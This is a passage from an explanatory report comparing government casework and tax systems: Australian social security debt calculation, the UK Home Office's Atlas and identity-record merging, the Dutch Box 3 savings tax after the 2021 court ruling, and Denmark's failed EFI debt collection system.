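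There is a reasonable case for this. Recalculation would have increased nearly a third of the affected debts, and for most people the outcome would have differed little. Spreading pay over the days on a payslip is also a fair guess when nobody knows which days someone worked. The main objection is that the government misread the law, raised the debts and then decided how much its own mistake was worth. If an agency can expect Parliament to approve its errors once there are too many to fix, it has less reason to look for them early. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 45, 2025-26* describes the Act as one of a series of laws responding to unlawful decisions by government agencies.

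People with affected debts from 2003 to 2020 can apply for compensation of $200 to $600 per debt. That is more than the error in a typical debt, but someone who lost much more still gets at most $600 and has to give up other claims against the government to receive it. The agency cannot easily identify the people who qualify, more than half of whom no longer receive benefits, so they have to apply on their own initiative. The deadline is 29 January 2027, according to Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026).

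The Act also does not change criminal convictions. Prosecutors have identified 159 people prosecuted between 2018 and 2023 whose debts involved apportionment. Rudge and O'Donovan argue that some of them might not have been charged, or might have received lighter sentences, if the agency had calculated their debts lawfully.

Parliament passed the Act while the High Court was considering what the old law had required. Matthew Chaplin, a casual grocery worker, had reported his pay after tax instead of before tax. His payslips showed how many hours he had worked but not on which days, and his employer had no record of the dates. He argued that the agency could not count wages if it did not know when he had earned them. One judge in the lower court had largely agreed, objecting that otherwise the legal test would change depending on which evidence survived. In June 2026 the High Court unanimously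 ruled against Chaplin in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026). It held that if the agency knew someone had received wages but not when they had earned them, it had to count the wages when the person received them. On that basis Chaplin owed $806.16, compared with $911.98 under apportionment.

The ruling made claimants bear the risk of missing records, but confirmed that the old law had a fallback other than apportionment. Under the 2025 Act, a new decision about payslips like Chaplin's would normally spread the wages anyway, because the payslips show which week they cover.

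### After the write-off

There is no successor to the ECE in the public record. The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the Australian government on technology, says in its online guidance only that the project would not continue. By 2021 a newer system had taken over from ISIS the job of sending about 90 percent of Centrelink's payments, but ISIS still calculated how much most people should get.

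The 2025 Act will make the system harder to replace. Australia has no time limit on recovering social security debts, so officials may still be reassessing wages from the 2000s when a new system is introduced. The law now requires those wages to be spread across fortnights, so the new engine, or a separate tool beside it, would have to support that calculation.

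## The British immigration casework system and the records it can hold

Services Australia could not identify the debts it had miscalculated because its records did not mark them. The Home Office, which runs Britain's immigration system, has similar trouble keeping track of people. In late 2025 it finished moving its work from the Case Information Database (CID), then about 25 years old, to a new system, Atlas. But at a hearing in January 2026, recorded in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), officials could not tell members of parliament how many refused asylum seekers remained in the country. The Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for the appeal tribunals, did not know how many times a given person had appealed.

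Part of the explanation is the data schema, the list of what a system can record. An official deciding one case needs that person's file, while an inspector looking for a pattern needs the same fact recorded the same way for everyone and a way to tell which records belong to the same person.

### Eight years from CID to Atlas

When someone applies online, the form goes straight into Atlas, which registers the case, runs checks and passes the case to an official. CGI, one of the suppliers, calls a case at this stage "ready to casework". The official completes a series of tasks and makes the decision, which Atlas sends to the applicant.

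The changeover took eight years, which the Home Office's *Transforming our caseworking system to improve outcomes for our users* (2025) attributes partly to Brexit, the pandemic and the new schemes for Afghans and Ukrainians. Asylum officials had to type the same information into both systems until April 2023. The Home Office expected to switch CID off that September, but The Register's *Decades-old Home Office asylum system misses EOL deadline* (2023) reports that it missed the date.

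The Home Office says that Atlas has doubled or even trebled the productivity of officials who handle applications such as student and skilled worker visas, and that closing the old systems saves millions of pounds a year. The productivity claim has some independent support. *An inspection of the Home Office's processing of family visas* (Neal, 2022) found that Atlas had significantly improved productivity in the team that decides on permanent residence for family members. The team's backlog fell from more than 15,000 cases in April 2021 to 9,220 in February 2022. But the pandemic had enlarged the backlog, and managers had also moved staff between teams to reduce it, so Atlas accounts for only part of the fall.

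Later inspectors were less satisfied. *An inspection of overstayers*, which covers March to October 2025, lists "fixing systems, in particular Atlas" among the improvements needed.

The old records also caused problems. In July 2023 the Home Office (2023) said that it had moved information from historic case files into Atlas, where officials could easily find it. Its 2025 account of the changeover mentions only data on current cases. Auditors who visited processing centres for the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) found staff still looking things up in CID, which had already closed, and some cases still carried their CID numbers. Some teams also kept spreadsheets because Atlas lacked functions they needed to manage their work. In January 2026 Simon Ridley, the Home Office's second most senior official, confirmed that CID was closed but acknowledged that some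 staff still worked from spreadsheets, which left the department with several records of the same person.

### Reasons for refusal and people who stop applying

Neal, then the independent inspector of borders and immigration, examined applications for permanent residence from the partners and parents of British citizens and settled residents. His team reviewed 83 applications between September 2021 and February 2022. The Home Office grants more than 95 percent of such applications. When it refused one, its letter did not explain the reasons in a way the applicant could easily understand, a problem inspectors had already found in 2015. Officials could add their own explanation to the standard letter, but his team found little sign that they did.

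An applicant who gets temporary permission instead of permanent residence has no right of appeal. They could ask the Home Office to reconsider, but only within 14 days and without new evidence. They had to show how the official had overlooked or misread the evidence, or departed from the law or official guidance. That is difficult when the letter doesn't make the official's reasoning clear. Atlas now helps to complete decision notices automatically, which saves time but gives officials one less occasion to write their own explanation.

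The Home Office also struggled to count these reconsideration requests. Neal reported 140 since January 2019, about 5 percent of refusals, and found that almost a third had succeeded. The department then checked its data and reduced its own count from 143 to 121, because it had counted people twice if they also began a legal challenge. Of the 71 requests without a legal challenge, 18, or about a quarter, had led to permanent residence. The department said it had never intended to offer reconsideration to people who received temporary permission, and blamed confusing guidance.

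Applicants whose household income is too low can still qualify for permanent residence in some cases, but only after ten years instead of five. They have to renew their permission several times, and the final application cost about £2,400, with no waiver for those who could not pay. Lawyers and support groups told the inspectors that some applicants dropped out, without ever being refused, when they lost income or fell ill. Senior managers had not known this. The Home Office did not collect the data to measure it, and did not break down the data it had by characteristics such as race or disability, so it could not check whether the route discriminated against anyone.

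This gap is hard to close with a casework system. Atlas creates a record when someone submits an application, so it creates none when someone stops applying. The Home Office could search for people whose permission had expired, but an expiry date does not show whether someone left Britain or stayed and could not afford the fee.

### How two people end up in one record

Atlas is linked to another new system, the Person Centric Data Platform (PCDP), which holds the identities that people have given in immigration applications over many years. The Home Office's data strategy, as quoted in Statewatch's *UK*, describes it as giving "a single view of individuals". In outline, the platform does this in three steps:

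1. Each application adds a set of personal details, identity documents and biometrics, such as a photograph.
2. The platform links the sets that appear to belong to the same person. The Home Office calls the resulting group an "identity island".
3. An official who looks someone up sees the contents of the island as that person's history.

If a link in the second step is wrong, the island contains two people's records. Suppose an adviser applies for two sisters on the same day and types the older sister's passport number into both forms. A platform that treats a shared passport number as proof of identity will put both applications in one island, along with any earlier applications by either sister. The younger sister's photograph may then appear beside the older sister's visa. A parliamentary question in April 2024 attributed the real cases to an "Identity Document Linking change", which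 suggests new linking rules caused at least some of them.

The looser a rule for linking records is, the more often it merges different people, and the stricter it is, the more often it splits one person across several records. Split records mostly take up officials' time, although they can hide information in the person's favour. A merged record can leave someone unable to show who they are. The Home Office has both problems, since the National Audit Office found that it was still working out which of its records belonged together.

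In March 2024 The Guardian reported that the errors had affected more than 76,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog to investigate country’s troubled immigration IT systems*. The Home Office acknowledged about 46,000 records with an identity problem. The two figures may not conflict, because one counts people and the other counts records. The Guardian's figure lies between the roughly 46,000 people affected if there was one record for each person and the roughly 92,000 affected if each record combined two people.

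Pursglove (2024), in *Immigration*, a written answer to Parliament, put the share of affected records at about 0.02 percent. Digital Watch's *UK immigration database error impacts thousands* reports that the platform covers 177 million people. The 46,000 affected records would be 0.026 percent of that total, so the 0.02 percent figure fits better if it excludes the 13,000 that the Home Office had already repaired. The 177 million must also include many people who applied years ago and no longer need anything from the Home Office. The share among people who had to prove their status that year would be more informative and could be much higher.

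According to Digital Watch, many of those affected could not prove they had the right to work, rent a home or receive state-funded medical treatment. Some received faulty identity cards or were delayed at the border. The government's own record was wrong, so they could not use it as proof.

Pursglove, then the immigration minister, denied that the platform had "misidentified" anyone and said the Home Office had known about merged identities "for some time". In *Immigration*, an answer to the House of Lords, Sharpe (2024) stressed that the fault was in the PCDP, not in Atlas. A week later he gave the same explanation to a bishop who had asked about both systems (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Southwark asks about errors in immigration data systems*, 2024). The distinction helps engineers locate the fault, but it makes little difference to a person whose application an official is deciding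 with someone else's details on the screen.

Changing the linking rule prevents new errors but does not separate records already merged. Someone has to decide who each photograph, document and visa belongs to. Sharpe said that a dedicated team was doing this "as quickly, and as carefully, as possible". But ministers said on 25 March that over 13,000 records had been repaired, and Pursglove gave the same figure on 9 May. Either the work had slowed or the department was reusing an old answer.

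The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened an investigation into both systems in March 2024.

### No number that follows a person

An asylum seeker's case can pass through the Home Office, a tribunal and a local council. The National Audit Office found that these bodies' systems share no unique identifier, so nobody can directly follow a case from beginning to end.

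Councils do not always learn when an asylum seeker moves into or out of their area. They may also hear late that someone who has been granted asylum is about to leave government accommodation and could become homeless. In December 2025 the government promised that councils would get notice within two days of such a person learning that their support would end. A month later it had not agreed when this would start.

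The tribunals have a similar difficulty with a new law that gives them 24 weeks to decide appeals by people in government accommodation. Their system cannot automatically identify these appellants, so staff have to do so by hand. Officials expected to connect the system to Atlas by spring 2026.

At the January hearing, Clive Betts, a member of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, asked why public bodies could not all use the same number for the same person. Rannia Leontaridi, who heads the Home Office's asylum group, answered that each asylum seeker already gets a number at the start and that the problem was that the systems were not connected. She confirmed that a shared number across government was the intention but had no timetable for it.

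Paul Kohler, who attended the hearing as a guest from Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, suggested using existing national insurance or health service numbers. Ridley objected that some asylum seekers have no right to work and that people stay for different lengths of time with different rights. This is a better argument against a national insurance number, which is tied to work and tax, than against a health service number. Kohler pointed out that everyone in the asylum system should at some point be able to use some part of the health service. Jo Farrar, the most senior official at the Ministry of Justice, raised the more practical objection that joining up all the existing numbers would be a longer and more complex job than having the tribunals adopt the Home Office's own.

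Less than three weeks after the hearing, Ridley wrote to the committee that the Home Office had no plans for a "Unique Application Number" because it would be impractical, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Second Permanent Secretary at the Home Office* (2026). The department can still connect Atlas to the tribunals if each system stores the other's number. This is manageable for two systems but much harder with several hundred councils and dozens of police forces. Any of them without a common number has to match people by details such as name and date of birth, which is how different people get mixed up.

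A single number could also spread errors. If the PCDP has merged two people's records, every organisation that relies on the Home Office's number could repeat the mistake. The department would need to correct its own records before sharing them, which is a reason for delay that its officials did not give at the hearing.

### Asylum policy without the figures

For its 2025 report, the National Audit Office asked for figures that would show how the asylum system works as a whole. The table lists some of the figures that officials could not provide or did not hold in complete or reliable form, and the questions those figures would help answer.

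| Missing figure | Department | What it would help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of further submissions, in which refused people send new evidence | Home Office | Whether the evidence usually has merit or mainly delays removal |
| Repeated appeals | Ministry of Justice | How much they add to the backlog |
| Asylum seekers without any state support | Home Office | How many may be destitute |
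| People who have absconded | Home Office | Whether the reporting rules work |
| Failed removals and their causes | Home Office | Which obstacles matter most |

The first two gaps matter for current policy. In November 2025 the government proposed to tighten the rules on further submissions and allow only one appeal per claim. It may have good reasons for this, but it cannot show from its records how often a second attempt corrects a wrong refusal. It also wants to change how courts interpret human rights in immigration cases, although existing appeals data do not show how many asylum seekers eventually won the right to stay because of their private or family life.

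Even when officials can give a figure, it may not measure what they were asked about. The auditors followed a sample of 5,000 people who had claimed asylum in January 2023 and found that 41 percent had open claims that nobody was progressing and were not waiting for an appeal or a decision on further submissions. When the committee asked how many people were in this position nationally, Leontaridi gave a figure of 224,000 but said it included appeals and further submissions. Ridley promised to send the correct number. According to Beyond the Vote, he wrote in his letter that there were just over 41,000 failed asylum seekers in the system at the end of June 2023, a count that was already two and a half years old.

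Leontaridi argued that officials do have data for their daily work and that the difficulty is checking it well enough to publish. This is plausible for some of the gaps, so a new field or number in Atlas would not fix everything. But Ridley would not promise that within a year he could say what had happened to people who had been refused but not removed. That promise should have been easier to make if the information already existed and only needed checking.

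The Public Accounts Committee published its conclusions in June 2026. According to EIN's *Public Accounts Committee warns asylum system is failing to cope*, it found that bad data "undermine Parliament's ability to assess performance". It called the government's uncertainty about who had left the country "shocking and unacceptable". *Home Office ditches legacy asylum database, keeps the spreadsheets* (Page, 2026) reports the committee's warning that senior officials cannot tell whether their measures are working and that Parliament cannot judge whether the money is well spent. The two departments spent about £4.9 billion on asylum in 2024–25.

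The government replied in August in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026). It accepts the committee's recommendation of a data plan for the whole asylum system and promises an initial review by December 2026. It intends to agree common definitions, reduce manual workarounds and make the systems work together better, but does not mention a shared number. It also agrees to send the committee its best estimate of how many failed asylum seekers are in the country, but admits that "significant challenges" have kept it from updating the official estimate.

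### Who can change Atlas

The Home Office says it can adapt Atlas as immigration priorities change because the system is "owned and built by us". Ownership does help, because the Home Office should be able to hire another firm to work on Atlas without replacing it, whereas Michigan bought a supplier's ready-made product. But the department still depends on outside firms. CGI designed and built components that connect Atlas to other government systems, and a contract notice published by the Home Office (2026) in July shows how hard it can be to replace a supplier.

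The notice concerns the part of Atlas that handles asylum. The Home Office tried to award a new contract for this work in 2025, but withdrew the competition after a legal challenge. It resumed talks with possible bidders in June 2026. To keep the service running, it extended the existing contract by four months and raised its value by 50 percent of the original amount.

At a steady rate of spending, four more months would add 50 percent to a contract's value only if the contract had originally been meant to last eight months. This one was probably meant to last longer, so much of the increase is likely to pay for something besides the extra time, such as additional work or higher costs than planned. The notice refers to "value uplifts" needed to continue the service. The Home Office described the extension as the minimum needed. It could hardly have let the contract lapse, since Atlas also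 supports digital visas and travel permits, and this put the existing supplier in a strong bargaining position.

The dispute coincides with the asylum reforms, which will require changes to the software. Refugee status will become temporary, and refugees will have to wait 20 years for permanent residence, so Atlas will have to keep track of them for much longer. The government also plans to move asylum appeals from the tribunals to a new independent body. Emma Churchill, the Ministry of Justice official responsible for courts policy, told the committee that this body would have separate systems, which the Home Office would again have to connect.

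## The Dutch tax on savings and a court ruling the computers could not carry out at once

The Home Office took eight years to move from CID to Atlas, and the Dutch tax office has yet to replace its own system almost five years after a court ruling made that necessary. It taxes savings and investments on the return the law assumes people earned, which can be far more than they actually earned. In December 2021 the Supreme Court found that this violated human rights. Parliament has since patched the old method, but a tax on actual returns, once planned for 2025, will not start before 2029.

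### A return the law assumed

Dutch income tax sorts income into three "boxes". Box 1 is mostly wages, Box 2 is income from a large stake in a company, and Box 3 is income from savings and investments, including second homes. When this system began in 2001, the law treated everyone as earning 4 percent on their Box 3 wealth and taxed that assumed return at 30 percent. The tax office therefore needed to know what people owned, but not what each deposit or share had earned them.

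In early 2026 a state secretary (a junior minister) told the Dutch parliament that the assumed return had been meant as a temporary step towards taxing actual returns. The state secretary believed that later governments had kept it mainly for practical and budgetary reasons.

From 2017 the law assumed that wealthier people invested more of their money, and it split everyone's wealth accordingly. Eerste Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026), which contains the government's written answers to the Senate, reproduces the split that applied in 2022:

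| Wealth above the exemption | Treated as savings | Treated as investments |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €50,650 | 67% | 33% |
| €50,650 to €962,350 | 21% | 79% |
| Above €962,350 | 0% | 100% |

The official return for that year was −0.01 percent on the savings part and 5.53 percent on the investment part. Suppose a single woman had €250,650 in a savings account, owned no investments and received €200 in interest. The first €50,650 was exempt. The law treated €65,299 of the remaining €200,000 as savings and €134,701 as investments:

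assumed return = (€65,299 × −0.0001) + (€134,701 × 0.0553) ≈ €7,442

At a tax rate of 31 percent, she owed €2,307, more than eleven times her interest. Someone who invested the same sum in shares and made €20,000 owed the same tax.

### What the Supreme Court ordered

The judgment of 24 December 2021, which the Dutch call the Christmas judgment, concerned the tax for 2017 and 2018. According to Raad van State (2024), the court held that the system breached the right to property in combination with the principle of equal treatment. Both come from the European Convention on Human Rights. The court ordered the tax office to charge the taxpayer only on the actual return, rather than leaving the remedy to parliament.

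The tax office could not do this for everyone because it did not have the figures. But tax returns already listed bank deposits and investments separately, so the government replaced the assumed mix of assets with each person's real one and kept an assumed rate for each kind of asset. It applied this method first to the years up to 2022, and then to later years through a bridging act, which Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2022) explains. The new method solved the problem for most savers, but not for investors who had a bad year. The table shows what the woman in the example would owe for 2022 under each method, and what an investor with the same wealth whose shares fell in value would owe.

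| | Assumed mix, assumed rates | Real mix, assumed rates | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saver with €200 in interest | €2,307 | €0 | €62 |
| Investor whose shares fell | €2,307 | €3,429 | €0 |

For tax years up to 2022, the tax office charged the lower of the first two amounts, so this investor still owed €2,307 despite making a loss.

The government had considered letting taxpayers prove a lower return, an alternative listed in the 2022 memorandum. In June 2024 the Supreme Court in effect imposed such an arrangement. It ruled that the patched method breached the same rights whenever someone's actual return was below the assumed return, and that such a person owed tax only on the actual return. The court defined the actual return to include interest, dividends, rent and changes in value, even on assets the owner has not sold, with no correction for inflation.

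### Who has to prove what

Parliament codified this right in 2025. The tax office still starts from the assumed return, and a taxpayer who earned less has to calculate the actual return and show it. This takes minutes for someone with one savings account, but someone with a flat they rent out and shares at two banks has to establish what each was worth at the beginning and end of the year and what went in and out. Anyone who finds this too difficult, or never hears of the right, pays tax on money they did not earn.

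Taxpayers who prove a lower return cannot deduct costs, except interest on debts. In the memorandum to the act, published by the Tweede Kamer, the House of Representatives, the government attributes this to the Supreme Court's rulings. It also warns that the arrangement makes supervision harder and requires considerably more staff. According to the record of the vote in the Eerste Kamer, the Senate, a speaker for the farmers' party BBB called the act legally vulnerable and barely enforceable, and thought taxpayers would be no worse off without it. Another party had worried about mass claims but accepted the state secretary's assurances.

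The treasury carries a different burden, because the right works in only one direction:

taxed return = the lower of the assumed return and the actual return, but never less than zero

In a simplified example with no exemption, two investors each have €100,000 and the assumed return is 6 percent. The first earns €4,000 in each of two years and pays tax on €8,000. The second gains €12,000 and then loses €4,000, which also comes to €8,000, but pays tax on only €6,000 because the taxable gain is capped at the assumed return and the loss counts as zero. The state collects less than it would by taxing only assumed returns or only actual returns, and investors whose returns fluctuate widely benefit most. The court ruling was meant to protect savers from an unfair tax, but it also unintentionally lowered taxes for investors.

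Every year without a new system costs the treasury about €2 billion, roughly half of the government's forecast revenue from Box 3, according to the tax publisher Nextens. Compensation for past years may cost less than expected, which could be because people overpaid less than forecast or because many of those entitled to money never asked for it. Dagblad010's *Kabinet heeft nog geen vijfde van gemiste inkomsten box 3 gedekt* (2026) reports that the government wants to use more than €3 billion of this probable windfall to help pay for changes to the planned new tax.

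### Four missed dates

The planned start moved from 2025 to 2026, then to 2027 and 2028, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Box 3 blijft nog jaren staan* (2026). In November 2026 the government postponed it again, to 2029.

The legislation was late too. In June 2024, two and a half years after the judgment, the government sent its bill for a tax on actual returns to the Council of State, which advises on all Dutch bills. That November the council advised the government to reconsider the design and look at alternatives. The House received the bill in May 2025 and passed it in February 2026, according to Meijburg's *Stand van zaken nieuwe box 3-stelsel na plenaire behandeling* (2026). Parliament had no bill to debate on 1 January 2025, the first planned start date, and the House had not yet voted a year later, so the tax office would have missed both dates even with new software.

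The computers may still have contributed to the delay. A ministry has less reason to hurry a bill if it knows its tax office cannot carry it out soon, and practical difficulties had already helped keep the "temporary" system of 2001 in place for two decades. But after the judgment, politics and the design of the tax took up much of the time.

The main dispute was over gains that exist only on paper. The bill would have taxed most investments every year on their change in value, whether or not the owner had sold them. Only gains on property and shares in start-ups would have gone untaxed until sale. In March 2026 the cabinet told parliament that it was considering a change, and that the Senate could adjust its timetable to allow for it. When the Senate debated the bill on 30 June, one speaker objected that such a tax would be an international novelty (Eerste Kamer, *Wet werkelijk rendement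 box 3*, 2026). The governing parties in the Senate were also uneasy, although two of them, CDA and VVD, had voted for the bill in the House.

The Dutch Senate can only accept or reject a bill, so to change one already before it, the government has to send a second bill through the House. It did so that autumn, proposing to tax most financial investments only when the owner sells at a profit. A few kinds of asset would stay under the yearly tax on paper gains until 2030.

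### Software, staff and missing figures

This change came little more than a year before the planned start in January 2028, and the tax office's capacity then became decisive. In its own feasibility assessment, the tax office judged the amended plan unworkable for 2028, according to *Advies over de Novelle uitbreiding vermogenswinstbelasting box 3* (2026), a summary by the Council of State (Raad van State) of its advice. Running two kinds of tax side by side for two years would take 252 full-time staff and about €31 million in extra costs. The council noted that the tax office already had years of other work ahead and faced new budget cuts. It advised the government to withdraw the original bill, not to submit the amending one, and to write a new bill that would switch everything at once in 2030.

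It is harder to tell how much of this is a shortage of programmers. The government told the Senate that the original bill would require 203 staff in 2027, 599 in 2028, 1,023 in 2030 and 877 every year from 2031. The permanent need for almost 900 suggests that most of them would answer questions and check tax returns, since the number should drop sharply once the system works if most were building software. An annex on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site, supports this reading. It attributes the extra staff partly to the bill's complexity, which invites errors and disputes. That work would remain even with newer software, though a simpler tax might remove it.

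The missing figures are a separate problem, and the tax office cannot solve it alone. Suppose someone buys shares for €10,000 that are worth €12,000 at the end of the year, then sells them for €15,000 the following year. The original bill would have taxed €2,000 in the first year and €3,000 in the second. To check this, the tax office needs the value at the start and end of each year and any money that went in or out. The amended bill taxes the whole €5,000 in the second year, so someone also has to know what the shares cost, though they may have been bought many years ago through a different bank. The Council of State warned that until 2030 the tax office would lack some of the outside information it needs to check such gains.

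Banks had already done much of the technical work for the original bill and now have to make extensive changes again. Toine Gorissen of the Dutch Banking Association told senators in November that banks must record the right data for millions of accounts from the first day of the tax year (Eerste Kamer, *Deskundigenbijeenkomst over novelle box 3*, 2026). Banks cannot start until they know the exact rules. House members Grinwis and Van Brenk filed a motion on the bottlenecks in this data supply (*Motie van de leden Grinwis en Van Brenk over de knelpunten*, 2026).

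Ministers gave conflicting accounts of the problem. The day after the council published its advice, the finance minister, Eelco Heinen, did not rule out 2028 and said the tax office considered it feasible. He said the difficulty was mainly at the banks. This is hard to reconcile with the tax office's own assessment. Eelco Eerenberg, the state secretary for the tax office, said the practical problems had become clear only in the previous few days (Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026)). Three weeks later Bernard Devilee, who runs the tax office's Box 3 programme, told senators that 2029 was realistic if the government resolved the points raised by the banks and tax advisers. He added that his staff would have to build two systems and then convert them in 2030.

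An agency that gains from delay can use a lack of capacity as an excuse. Until 2021 the Dutch state did gain, because it collected tax on returns that savers never received. Now each year of delay costs it about €2 billion, and it has still postponed the new tax, so the recent practical obstacles are probably real. Politicians also caused some of them, since redesigning a tax fourteen months before its start would strain most tax offices, whatever the age of their software. Decades of not collecting figures on actual returns contribute at least as much to the lock-in as old code does.

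### The position in December 2026

The House passed the amending bill on 12 November. According to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer stemt in met box 3-belasting op vermogenswinst* (2026), three right-wing opposition parties supported it, which makes a Senate majority likely. That evening the House also voted to lower the regular Box 3 rate from 36 to 35.5 percent and to charge a higher rate on returns above €60,000 a year (Hart van Nederland, *Meerderheid Tweede Kamer stemt in met belastingplan, inclusief miljonairstaks*, 2026).

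If the Senate agrees, most investments will probably come under the new tax from 2029, while a small group will be taxed on paper gains for one year and join them in 2030. Eerenberg admitted that the plan had "imperfections" but asked the House not to amend it much further, because changes could disrupt the timetable (Nieuws.nl's *Box 3-wet ingewikkeld* (2026)). The practical deadline had begun to limit what parliament could change, apart from the rates.

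The redesign, which ends the taxation of paper gains from 2028, will cost €21.8 billion up to 2040, according to a finance ministry table, and the government has covered about €4.2 billion of that. Heinen defended the remaining €17.6 billion by arguing that the Senate would have rejected the original bill and left the present system in force, with a shortfall of up to €26 billion by 2040 (Nieuws.nl's *Heinen* (2026)). Spread over the 13 years from 2028, a €26 billion shortfall is €2 billion a year, which matches Nextens's estimate. His comparison depends on how certain the Senate was to reject the bill, and the doubts there came mainly from his own party and a coalition partner.

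Neither bill is law yet. The Senate plans to debate the amending bill on 14 and 15 December if the government answers its written questions in time, according to Eerste Kamer's *Nieuws uit de commissies van 1 december 2026* (2026). Until a new system starts, the tax office will keep assuming a return, and taxpayers who earned less will have to prove it. A working group meant to help get the new tax ready in time will hold its first meeting on 15 December.

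## Denmark's automated debt collection system and its shutdown

The Dutch tax office can keep using its old method while it waits for a new one, but the Danish tax authority, then called SKAT, could not do the same with its debt collection system, EFI (Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem, "one common collection system"). Two years after EFI went live, the government's lawyers found that it was taking money for debts the state no longer had the right to collect. SKAT suspended all automatic collection on 8 September 2015, the date of the lawyers' report. Eleven years later, officials are still sorting out the old debts.

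### One authority, one system and fewer staff

Until 2005, several Danish authorities collected public debts such as unpaid taxes, fines and childcare bills. In February 2005, the tax minister introduced a bill meant to lead to a single collection authority, set of rules and system by 2007, according to Folketingets Ombudsmand (2014), the parliamentary ombudsman. SKAT, the tax authority, took over the work but kept using several older systems until September 2013, when it began moving the debts recorded in them into EFI, the new shared system.

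EFI was the most expensive of six projects to modernise SKAT's computers. In its *Report on SKAT's (the Danish customs and tax administration) system modernization project* (2015), the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, criticised how SKAT ran them. By June 2014 the six projects had cost about 1.5 billion kroner (roughly €200 million), almost three times the original plan, and some were five years late. SKAT could not produce budgets or accounts for the individual projects, so the exact cost of EFI is unknown.

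SKAT had counted on staff savings long before the software worked. It expected the programme's six projects to save 905 full-time jobs, 315 of them through EFI, but they had saved only 190 by the time of the audit. Because the 190 covers all six projects, it does not show whether SKAT had already let too many debt collectors go. Unpaid public debts meanwhile rose from 56 billion kroner in 2006 to 80.4 billion in 2012, according to *Redegørelse om Ét Fælles Inddrivelsessystem* (2015), a report by the tax ministry (Skatteministeriet). According to a ministry statement, the minister told parliament that the expected savings had not come because EFI was late. SKAT therefore had a strong financial reason to launch, and the auditors thought it too willing to take risks.

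### From an unpaid bill to a deduction from pay

When someone ignored a public bill and the reminders, the creditor sent the debt to SKAT with its type and dates. EFI sent another reminder, calculated what the person could afford and ordered a payment plan. Payments were supposed to cover a person's debts in an order set by law. If an instalment was more than five days late, EFI usually warned the person that it would take money from their pay, and then did so. If the state owed the person money, EFI immediately kept it to cover the debt.

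Automated collection depended on the date when a debt lapses, after which the creditor can no longer demand payment. Some events, such as notifying the debtor of a deduction from pay, restart the limitation period. EFI was designed to write off each debt as soon as it lapsed, but nobody switched that function on. Staff had to write off lapsed debts by hand and fell behind. The software did not exclude lapsed debts from payment plans or deductions from pay.

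The table follows an invented debtor, Mette, whose debt lapses after three years. The 340 days between the reminder and the payment plan match a delay that the government's lawyers found when they tested the system.

| Date | What happens | Lapse date on record | Can the state still collect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2011 | Mette fails to pay a bill | 1 May 2014 | Yes |
| 1 October 2013 | The system sends a reminder | 1 May 2014 | Yes |
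| 1 May 2014 | The debt lapses, but nobody writes it off | 1 May 2014 | No |
| 6 September 2014 | The system orders a payment plan | A new, later date | No |
| October 2014 | Mette misses an instalment and the system prepares to take money from her pay | The later date | No |

SKAT ran searches to exclude debts that had lapsed or were about to lapse from new collection attempts. Mette's debt could pass such a search in October 2013 because it had seven months left. In September 2014 the system treated the payment plan as an interruption and overwrote the correct lapse date. Her debt then looked valid, so a search for lapsed debts would no longer find it.

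The data schema made such errors more likely. It had one field for the lapse date and no way to record that the period was suspended or that an extra period applied. Staff sometimes used the field as a reminder to look at a case again, and some debts had fictitious dates. The system also recorded all the interest on a debt under a single date, although each portion lapses three years after it accrues. The earliest of this interest dated from 1 August 2013, so the lawyers could predict that the fault would start causing unlawful collection on 1 August 2016.

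Some errors favoured debtors. SKAT admitted that it had unintentionally let about 1.3 billion kroner of debt lapse in 2014, according to DKNYT's *85 mio. kr. kommunal gæld forældet*.

### Why SKAT had to stop

Kammeradvokaten, the government's legal adviser, described these faults in *Rapport om legalitetsanalyse af EFI-delsystemfunktionaliteter, Lønindeholdelse, Tvungne Betalingsordninger, og Betalingsevneberegning Budget* (2015). EFI had hardly any reliable documentation, and SKAT did not fully know what the system decided automatically, so the lawyers worked this out from workshops with staff and from test cases.

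They reported that 784,149 debts, or 3.9 percent, had lapsed according to the system's own records. The figure includes debts with a wrong lapse date and debts that had lapsed for only one of several people who owed them, and it misses lapsed debts whose date the system had overwritten, so it is not a count of unlawful collections.

EFI also never gave people a chance to comment before it ordered a payment plan, which in principle made every such order invalid. When SKAT's register had no valid address for someone, the system ordered deductions from their pay without telling them, even if they had given SKAT another address. People who thought a payment was too high could send in a household budget, but about 4,000 were waiting, some since June 2014, and staff dealt with the newest first.

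Kammeradvokaten set out SKAT's duties in a separate note, *Notat om SKATs anvendelse af Ét Fælles Inddrivelsessystem (EFI) m.v* (2015). Decisions made by a computer must meet the same legal requirements as decisions made by an official. An agency with a concrete and well-founded suspicion that its software treats people unlawfully must fix the software, correct its results by hand before they affect anyone, or stop using it. By this standard, the Australian officials who kept cancelling benefits while they waited for legal advice would have had to act months earlier.

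The lawyers said SKAT staff could still use the stored information to collect debts by hand, and that functions that did not affect people directly could continue. SKAT also had to reopen unlawful decisions, but only where it could identify them, which was hard once the system had replaced the dates.

Outside overseers had noticed the delays but not the unlawful deductions. The auditors' January 2015 conclusions covered money, management and missed deadlines. In 2014 the ombudsman had called the course of events unsatisfactory and asked for the result of a review of SKAT's IT department. While waiting for it, he learned from newspapers that lawyers were examining EFI, according to a follow-up by Folketingets Ombudsmand.

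Repairing EFI seems to have been unrealistic. A draft report by the consultancy Accenture, quoted in DKNYT's *SKATs dyre it-systemer bør droppes*, concluded that some of EFI's basic faults could never be fixed. SKAT abandoned the project and collected debts by hand, using selected parts of EFI, as Rigsrevisionen (2017) confirmed. The ministry sued the supplier, KMD, for 692 million kroner and settled for 200 million, half of it in discounts on other contracts (DKNYT's *KMD betaler 200 mio. kr. for det problemramte EFI-system*). Unlike the suppliers in Michigan so far, KMD paid something for its part in the failure, but a discount also ties the customer more closely to the supplier.

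### A successor that checks debts first

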